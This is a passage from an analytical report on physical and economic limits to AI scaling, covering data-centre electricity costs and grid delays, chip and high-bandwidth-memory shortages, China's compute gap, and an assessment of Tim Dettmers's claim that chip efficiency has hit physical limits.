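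The best argument against Altman's claim is that electricity makes up a small part of the cost of AI. The 1 GW site described earlier, with 570,000 H100s, would use 8.76 billion kWh a year if it ran at full power. Data centres paid 8.7 cents per kWh, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study, so the electricity would cost $760 million a year. The same study puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so the chips would cost $17.1 billion, or $3.4 billion a year if the owner replaces them after five years (an assumption, since companies differ).

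| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | Electricity at 8.7 cents | Electricity at 17.4 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Electricity | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $4.2 billion | $4.9 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by 18%. The true figure is probably lower, because the table leaves out buildings, networking and staff. It may rise in future, because computing per dollar has improved faster than computing per watt. Epoch AI expected a dollar's worth of chips to draw twice as much power by 2030, in which case doubling the price of electricity would add about 30%.

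The same arithmetic limits how much an energy breakthrough could save. If Exowatt reached its target of one cent per kWh, the bill for this site would fall by about $670 million a year, or 16% of the total. Developers gain more than that from one year's improvement in chips. Abundant fusion power at today's prices would also be worth more to them than cheap power they had to wait for.

Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for an isolated site at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud company earns $10–12 billion a year from each gigawatt, so a six-month delay in getting power loses about as much revenue as the whole plant costs. That explains why companies accept inefficient engines and expensive fuel cells. Plant costs have also risen well above Epoch AI's 2024 assumption of about $900 million per gigawatt for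 a gas plant, though part of the difference is the spare capacity that an isolated site needs.

These are only the developers' costs. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, describes a study of four US grids by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University. They found that data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that came with their growth in 2025. Other customers bore the remaining 62%.

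### Can money buy an earlier place in the queue?

Many analysts think the cost argument misses the point, because developers have to wait for transformers to be made, however much they offer to pay. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on US computing. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) contrasts the US with China, which can keep adding power plants but is short of chips.

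Data center projects are often delayed. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) cites figures from Currence, a firm that tracks large projects. Developers had scheduled about 16 GW to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction in July, and Currence expected 30–50% of the year's capacity to be late. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that 50–60% of projects would miss the one- or two-year schedules their developers were counting on. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) attributes the delays partly to shortages of skilled workers.

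Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how a rich company can face delays in getting power. Its developer first applied to run gas turbines, with emission limits just below the level that triggers a full federal review. The applications drew more than 7,000 public comments, and in April 2026 the developer withdrew them and switched to fuel cells. In August the state's supreme court halted the new permit process. The date for the site's gas pipeline also passed that month without an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the site to reach full power in mid-2028.

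A buyer can get a turbine sooner by paying more. Companies that no longer need the turbines they ordered now sell their delivery slots, which can cut the wait from about five years to about two. In one published sale, the buyer paid 46% more than the original price, including all costs. But these sales only move one customer ahead of another. Factories have to expand for total supply to grow, and engine makers are expanding faster than turbine makers. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO, an Austrian manufacturer, plans to go from 3.5 GW a year to about 10 GW by 2030. The number of companies with large orders for on-site generators rose from 12 to 22 in a year. High prices are drawing in new supply, but with a lag of several years.

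Late projects are also weaker evidence than they seem, because announcing a data centre takes little commitment and many announced projects never had a customer or a site. Sites where construction was well advanced are better evidence. In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* named five that would probably pass 1 GW of total power during 2026. By November, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were above 1 GW and OpenAI's site at Abilene was at about 1 GW, based on Epoch AI's figures for computing hardware and its usual allowance for cooling. The other two, which Microsoft was due to complete in March and Meta in May, were apparently still just short. These are estimates from satellite images and permits, and individual figures can be off by 40%. They suggest delays of months rather than years at the largest sites.

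Arshad's headline comparison, from the insurance broker Howden, is that power to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000 and US grid capacity only 2%. The strain on the grid that Howden describes is real, but most of it is still to come. Data centres take about 5% of grid capacity, so 19% growth uses roughly one of the two percentage points that the grid adds each year. If both rates continue, data centres will need all of the grid's growth by about 2030.

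Politics may be harder to deal with than equipment. In November 2026 voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that the elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). No energy breakthrough would remove this obstacle entirely, although a quiet, clean power source that did not raise anyone's bills would surely meet less opposition.

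Electricity has held AI back to some extent, as the critics say. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. But training compute stayed on its earlier trend between 2024 and 2026, and capability rose faster than before. Developers were waiting for grid connections, permits and turbines, which are part of building more energy infrastructure and don't require a breakthrough.

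### Fusion, small reactors and data centres in orbit

Fusion played no part in this. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft, but the on-site power AI companies are ordering comes from gas-powered turbines, engines and fuel cells.

Small nuclear fission reactors, which companies hope to build in factories, are closer but still years away. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues expected them to contribute little new power for about three years. The National Center for Energy Analytics estimates in *The Rise of AI* that new nuclear plants of any kind will take five to ten years, and expects gas to dominate until then. Amazon's 2024 contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania adds no generating capacity because the plant already exists.

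Data centres in orbit would run on solar panels and need no grid connection. But rockets would have to carry every chip into orbit, and in a vacuum they could lose heat only by radiating it. In June 2026 Works in Progress described Google as still exploring the possibility.

Altman's other candidate, solar power with batteries, has done much better. Between December 2020 and September 2025, peak solar output on the main Texas grid rose from 4 GW to almost 30 GW, and the grid's batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW. This counts as a build-out because manufacturers made existing kinds of panels and batteries cheaper each year and didn't have to invent new ones. It hasn't yet changed how AI companies get their power. Data centres took about 60% of their energy from non-renewable sources in 2020 and about 65% in 2026, because gas can run all night. At a solar site with no grid connection,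 a short circuit may also fail to trip ordinary circuit breakers, because panels and batteries deliver only a little more than their normal current into it.

### When Altman could still be right

Epoch AI found in a 2024 study that developers could afford almost any amount of power if its price stayed near current levels, but that going beyond about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort. AI's demand in the US could reach that point around 2030. If it then doubled in a year, developers would need another 100 GW that year. The two largest turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, plan to produce a little over 50 GW a year between them by 2030, for all customers worldwide. Another doubling, to 400 GW, would bring AI's demand close to the 477 GW that the whole US generated on average in 2023.

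More efficient chips or slower growth in demand would delay that moment. Solar power could also grow faster than gas, since factories can make panels by the million. But at several hundred gigawatts, the sites would need a lot of land, overnight storage and long transmission lines, all of which are slow or expensive to obtain today. A compact power source that was quick to build would then be worth far more than the 16% that cheap electricity would save now. Altman's claim was wrong about the years since 2024, but it could come true in the 2030s if AI companies still want to double their power every year.

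## The shortage of advanced chips and memory

Since 2023, AI companies have wanted more chips than the industry could make. By 2026 they were ordering so much memory that phones and laptops had become much more expensive. Chips are a more plausible limit on AI progress than electricity because only a few companies make them, in factories that take years to build.

### How an AI chip is made

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU is several pieces of silicon in one package. Two large logic dies do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of memory beside them hold the data. Blackwell goes through five stages of production: design, lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging.

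Designing chips takes engineers and software but no factory. The largest designers are NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon. NVIDIA's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but its rivals can grow quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google chips it shipped, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But even a good design is of little use without factory time to produce the chips.

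In lithography, a machine uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Chip makers with older machines can print a fine pattern in several passes instead, but this is slower, costs more and goes wrong more often. US export controls keep the extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own before 2030.

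Fabrication turns the printed wafers into working logic dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the two most advanced generations in wide use, known as 5 nm and 3 nm. A new factory takes years to bring into production. TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. The company planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

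The stacks beside the logic dies are high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack has several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, connected so that data can flow out very fast. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on components rose from 52% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, while the share for logic dies stayed at 13–14%.

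Advanced packaging joins logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin plate of silicon with thousands of tiny wires, which carries far more data than a circuit board could. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Adding packaging capacity is faster than building chip factories. INDmoney's *TSMC's Monopoly Isn't Chips; It's the Glue Holding AI Together*, an article from an investment app, puts TSMC's packaging capacity at about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 75,000 a year later, with a target of at least 125,000 for the end of 2026.

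Logic wafers, HBM and packaging have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but which is scarcest has changed. In September 2023, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, blamed packaging for the shortage of AI chips and expected it to ease in about a year and a half. He was roughly right, since Epoch AI also names packaging as the main bottleneck until early 2025. Epoch AI found that over 2025 as a whole, the four big AI chip designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could still get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phone and laptop processors, but they had hardly any other buyers to outbid for HBM and packaging.

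Memory became the most serious shortage in 2026, but the others continued. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) described 3 nm wafers as scarce by April and packaging as still so short that orders were going to TSMC's competitors, including Amkor and Intel.

### Why memory limits the speed of answers

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. Take the 70-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier, which needs about 140 billion operations per token. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common format for running models, the whole model is 35 gigabytes (GB). NVIDIA's B300, a version of Blackwell, can read 8,000 GB a second from its memory and perform up to 13.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in that format. For one token:

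reading: 35 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 4.4 milliseconds

arithmetic: (140 × 10⁹) ÷ (13.5 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 0.01 milliseconds

Reading from memory takes about 420 times as long as the arithmetic, so the chip can produce at most about 230 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic units are. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed of the answer.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, so serving 100 users takes hardly more reading than serving one. But the chip also stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in each conversation (the KV cache) so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, and it reads these back for every new token.

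Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up 500 GB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens has about 0.28 GB of stored results. At that rate, a conversation of 128,000 tokens has about 4.5 GB, and the stored results of 110 such conversations are as much data to read as the model itself. Conversations can easily reach that length when programmers give an AI agent a large body of code to work on.

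When a chip processes a prompt, it can handle all the tokens in parallel, so arithmetic limits its speed and some memory bandwidth is left over. Operators therefore process new prompts while the chip is also writing answers for other users. They also use a small model to guess several tokens ahead and have the large model check the guesses in one pass, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Training depends less on memory bandwidth than writing answers does, because each time the chip reads the parameters, it uses them for a huge batch of tokens.

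Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 870 simultaneous users, if their conversations are about 8,000 tokens long. With fewer users, memory bandwidth limits the rack's speed. Real systems perform worse than calculated. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth, though the 30% figure also reflects time spent sending data between chips.

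Operations per second are an incomplete measure of how much AI the world can run. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### The memory shortage of 2026

*Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, explains how AI came to affect the price of phones. The same companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM, which compete for wafers and factory space. When AI companies offered more money for HBM and other server memory, manufacturers switched production to it instead of expanding output of memory for phones and PCs. IDC called this "a zero-sum game" and expected global DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026, less than usual.

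IDC left its official forecasts for 2026 unchanged at the time but added a pessimistic scenario. The shortage turned out far worse than that. The table compares the scenario with IDC's figures from a year later, as reported in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) and 凤凰网's Chinese article *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026).

| Change in 2026 | Pessimistic scenario, December 2025 | IDC's figures, December 2026 |
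|---|---|---|
| Average phone price | up 6–8% | up 28.7% |
| Phone shipments | down 5.2% | down 14% |
| Average PC price | up 6–8% | up about 20% in the first nine months, 34.8% in the last quarter |
| PC shipments | down 8.9% | down 13.9% |

IDC expects phone prices to rise another 16.5% in 2027, to an average of $682, and PC prices another 15.7%. Cheap phones are affected most, because their makers have thin profit margins and must pass on the cost. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to ship about 180 million in 2027.

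AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that average prices rose by 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and the Chinese company CXMT are due to expand their capacity in 2028, but much of the new output will go to AI and servers first. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028. Gangwar cites industry sources who think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

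So far buyers of phones and PCs have borne much of the shortage, while AI companies have mostly outbid them. But AI companies have had to adjust too. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA is reducing the memory specifications of its main GPU for 2027 because memory is scarce and expensive. TechSpot reports that some data centre operators have bought chips before they had the power to run them, so chips can sit idle at one company while another is short of them.

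### Has supply kept up with demand?

Despite the shortages, the world's AI computing capacity is still growing fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin.

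Total installed computing power had grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. It cannot grow faster than sales for long, and the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported in November suggests that the two rates have already converged.

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the training compute of frontier models, which grows fivefold a year. Leading developers' use of chips has been able to outgrow the supply because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their use grew fivefold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, and they would need all of it after about two years. Epoch AI concludes that the whole build-out would have to speed up for scaling to continue, which would require "dramatic economic changes" because companies already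 invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI.

There is also the demand from users. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world could produce with the number people wanted. It estimated that NVIDIA's 3.4 million newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, could run a model of Kimi K2.6's size at the following speeds:

| Length of each request | Output tokens per second |
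|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The world's AI providers were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input, which takes less computing capacity to process. There was plenty of capacity for short requests. But if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could not supply the higher figure if the requests were long. Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, and concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near. Anthropic was already reducing users' quotas at peak hours.

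The tenfold figure is the weak part of this comparison because it counts tokens, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing them are. A small model can write a token with a fraction of the computing that a large one needs, and each year's small models match larger ones from the recent past. If much of the growth came from small models, demand for chips grew far less than tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges this and expects the largest models to become more expensive while everyday users switch to smaller ones. Higher prices would limit who uses the largest models, but they wouldn't stop models from improving.

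### China has the power but not the chips

China's AI companies have abundant electricity but few advanced chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 GW of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 GW in the US. The difference in chips is much larger. These are Epoch AI's 2026 estimates for NVIDIA and for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100.

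| | Huawei | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second, Ascend 950 and B300 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory bandwidth of those chips, GB per second | 1,600 or 4,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei thus makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the combined gap at roughly 25 times. Huawei cannot meet demand even at home. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

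Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the effect of the shortage on a single site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used sales records to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, which SpaceX now owns, or about 5% of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that another Epoch AI page gives for the largest site in November. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

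Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing hardware at 170 MW, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. A real H100, a chip from 2022, needs about 1,200 watts including its share of servers and switches. To match Colossus 2 with the same equipment, Huawei would need about 2.4 GW. China could find that much power, since it is a tenth of the country's data centre capacity. But Huawei would also need about 1.5 million of its Ascend 910C chips, and it had sold only 907,000 in total by March 2026. China can make up for inefficient chips with extra electricity, but it has too few chips to use that option fully.

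A larger Chinese site may now exist. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center built entirely on Chinese* (James, 2026) relays a report that the AI company Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. The power rating doesn't show how many chips are installed, and filling the site would take several times as many as Horinger has.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main reason for Huawei's low output. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before new US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year use Chinese-made HBM. Huawei has responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950. One is meant for processing prompts, where arithmetic is the limit, and appears to use slower,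 more plentiful memory. The other uses HBM and is meant for writing answers, where memory bandwidth is the limit.

Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose V3 model became famous for its low training cost, tried to train a later model on Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it could not complete a training run, and it went back to NVIDIA. Ascend chips have worked better for running finished models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

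Yet Chinese models are not far behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that they trail the best closed models by four months. Another comparison suggests a somewhat longer lag, since Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model in May 2026, scored about as well on Epoch AI's capability index as GPT-5 had in August 2025.

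Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so if compute alone determined capability, a lag of four to nine months would mean that Chinese developers were using between a third and three-fifths as much as the leaders. But Huawei's output is only about a twenty-fifth of NVIDIA's. The two ratios differ partly because Chinese companies also use chips from other Chinese designers, and from NVIDIA when they can get them, and can put a larger share of their chips into training. They may also have better methods, or gain from studying American models.

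The comparison between China and the US shows that plentiful electricity doesn't make up for a lack of advanced chips, and that the chip shortage limits how much AI computing China can build. It doesn't show that chips matter more than power everywhere, because the US has access to the chips and has had trouble with its grid. It also provides little evidence about how much computing a good model needs, because export controls changed several inputs at once and nobody can separate the effects of Chinese methods, imported chips and foreign models.

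### Two forecasts about chips

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow and perhaps already had. It cited the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the "traffic jams" that very large models caused between processors. CSET thought it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace. It expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and hardware, and on methods designed for particular applications.

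In CSET's own example, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing as AlexNet had in 2012, which implies 5.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI found that the rate since 2020 has been about fivefold, with a range of four to six, so there was no clear slowdown. CSET's case for a slowdown is stronger against the steeper trend that OpenAI published in 2018, which did end. In that trend, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year.

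CSET was right about the obstacles but underestimated how much companies would pay to overcome them. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chip supply remained limited, as CSET said, but grew quickly. Developers built clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips despite the traffic between processors. Algorithms and hardware also improved, as CSET had hoped, but developers used these gains in addition to more computing, not instead of it.

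Epoch AI was more optimistic about chips in its 2024 study of scaling to 2030. It identified packaging and HBM as the limits on production but expected manufacturers to expand both. It estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The central estimate would allow 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times what the trend required.

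This forecast still looks reasonable. Epoch AI now estimates that NVIDIA could produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 alone. One developer would get only part of that, but it could also use chips from two more years of production and from Google and others.

### New technology or more factories?

Most of the world can ease the shortage by building more factories, because the industry already knew how to make all the parts that ran short. Packaging was the tightest bottleneck until TSMC roughly doubled its capacity in a year with an existing process, which left packaging as one of several bottlenecks. Memory makers are also adding capacity for existing kinds of memory. They had reason to hesitate, since their industry, like gas turbine manufacturing, has a long history of booms followed by collapses. Newer generations of HBM are faster versions of a product that already works.

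More factories may still not be enough to keep up the recent pace. AI companies got much of their extra memory by taking it from other buyers, and they can't do that for much longer because they already have about half of the world's supply. If total supply grew by 16% a year, they would have only 2.7 times as much memory after two years even if they bought all of it, leaving none for phones and laptops. At the recent growth rate, AI computing would rise more than sixfold in that time. Designers can put less memory beside each arithmetic unit, but this would mainly hurt inference, which needs the bandwidth most. Growth in AI computing may well slow until the new factories open in 2028.

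A type of memory that gave much more bandwidth from each wafer would be very valuable in those years. NVIDIA has long-term plans to stack memory directly on top of the logic, which would shorten the connections further. But a slowdown caused by waiting for factories would end when they opened, even without such an invention.

Huawei's manufacturing partner can't print transistors as densely as TSMC without machines that China can't buy and has not yet managed to build. More factories with the older machines would help, but even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculated that Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA in 2028. China probably needs a breakthrough in lithography to close that gap, even though chip makers elsewhere have used the technology it lacks for years.

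## Tim Dettmers's argument that chips are near their physical limit

New factories increase the number of AI chips, but forecasts of AI progress also assume that each chip will keep getting more efficient. In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that this improvement is over. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything people can do. Dettmers helped develop the low-precision methods that recent chips rely on for much of their speed. He later disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text, mostly from his dictation.

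### The essay's argument

Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical. A chip has to bring information to its arithmetic units before they can combine it, and this takes longer when the information is farther away. For example, processors have several caches, small memories for data that the chip will soon need. The caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data is farther away.

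He adds that smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but improve data movement less, so designers give most of a chip's area to memory. A company could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply data fast enough, so most of that speed would be useless.

"GPUs maxed out in performance per cost around 2018," Dettmers writes. He attributes later gains to features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that copies data in the background, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He argues that any further change to the number format would improve either speed or memory use but worsen the other. He thought better ways of linking chips within a rack would still help, but expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

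Dettmers accepts that scaling works. But steady progress requires exponential growth in compute, and in his account better GPUs used to provide it while developers' costs rose only linearly. Without better GPUs, costs have to grow exponentially. He estimated that this left "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He doesn't expect new network designs to help much either, because he considers the transformer close to the physical optimum. He also argues that AGI would have to do physical work, for which training data is too expensive to collect, but that argument doesn't depend on chips.

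Few engineers would dispute that moving data takes more time and energy than arithmetic. But Dettmers's conclusion also requires two much stronger claims, that the efficiency of chips has stopped rising and that developers cannot compensate for more than a year or two by spending more money and using more power.

### Why smaller transistors now save less energy

A transistor is a switch. To turn it on, the chip charges a small piece of metal called the gate, and the energy needed is

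**E = ½ × C × V²**

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the gate holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Until about 2005, each new generation of chips made transistors about 30% smaller in each direction and lowered the voltage by 30% too. Capacitance fell to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, so each switch took only about a third of the energy. Twice as many transistors fitted on the same area and each could switch 1.4 times as fast, yet the chip produced no more heat than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

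It ended because a transistor never switches off completely. A transistor that works at a lower voltage must also turn on at a lower voltage, which makes it leak more current when it is off. Lowering the turn-on voltage by about a tenth of a volt increases the leak roughly tenfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that at a typical leak of 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would waste 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt rating. Real chips leak far less in total, partly because designers stopped lowering the voltage. With the voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor by 30% saves about 30% of the energy per switch instead of two-thirds.

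Wires have improved even less. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 trillionths of a farad per centimetre whatever the size of the transistors, and a modern chip contains kilometres of them. Ho and colleagues collected these typical energy costs, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
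| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 |

Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM thus takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as one operation on it. This supports Dettmers's point about data. However, the energy needed to move data grows only in proportion to the wire's length, so he overstates when he writes that the cost of movement grows with the square of the distance. The delay on a plain wire does grow that way.

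Progress has slowed as a result. According to measurements that Ho and colleagues cite, the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and has doubled every 2.7 years since. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors per dollar doubles about every two years. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* describes it as either stalled or close to physical limits, depending on the measure.

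### Why four bits is close to the end

Chip designers made up part of the loss by using shorter numbers. A simple multiplication circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows with the square of the numbers' length. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs at least 300 transistors. A 16-bit multiplier needs 16 times as many, about 4,800. Shorter numbers also use proportionally less memory and bandwidth.

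Neural networks can use such crude numbers because their output depends on sums over thousands of parameters, in which small rounding errors mostly cancel out. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. As the steps between values get coarser, the errors grow until the network needs extra parameters to compensate, which cancels the saving. In earlier research with Luke Zettlemoyer, Dettmers found that 4 bits usually gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. Designers have already halved the length three times, from 32 bits to 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and neither is likely to save as much as the earlier ones.

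So Dettmers is right that this source of progress is nearly exhausted, but it wasn't the only one. The next table uses NVIDIA's specifications to compare four generations of its chips at 16-bit precision. All four have tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, so those features cannot explain the improvement.

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
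| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |

Energy efficiency rose 5.4-fold in seven years, or about 27% a year. Dettmers's sentence was about cost rather than energy, but the data on cost also contradict him. Epoch AI found in 2024 that leading AI chips had become about 30% more cost-effective each year. It also found that raw operations per second had risen by only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter number formats supplying the rest. One-off features contributed a good deal, as he says, but the underlying improvement continued well after 2018.

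### Landauer's limit and the room that is left

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means forcing it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow that loss of disorder unless the surroundings gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum for one bit is

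**E = k × T × ln 2**

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvins, it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Comparing this with a real chip requires knowing how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates that an 8-bit operation erases ten bits. It loses eight by turning two 8-bit numbers into one, and intermediate steps account for the rest. Landauer's limit would then allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's best chips reach about 10¹³, which leaves room for an improvement of a few million times, rounded by Forethought to about a millionfold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go further.

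No ordinary chip could get near that limit. At such low energies, heat would constantly flip bits at random, and a reliable switch needs ten to a hundred times more energy. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a limit for the present kind of chip. They put the minimum energy per switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and assumed that a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The figure of 30 is for a bare multiplier in which a tenth of the transistors switch at any time, while 3,000 allows for control circuits, which take up much of a real GPU. The middle of the resulting range is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. When they included the energy lost in wires and through leakage, the estimate fell to 4.7 × 10¹⁵, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

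At an improvement of 40% a year, 200-fold would last

ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 15.7 years

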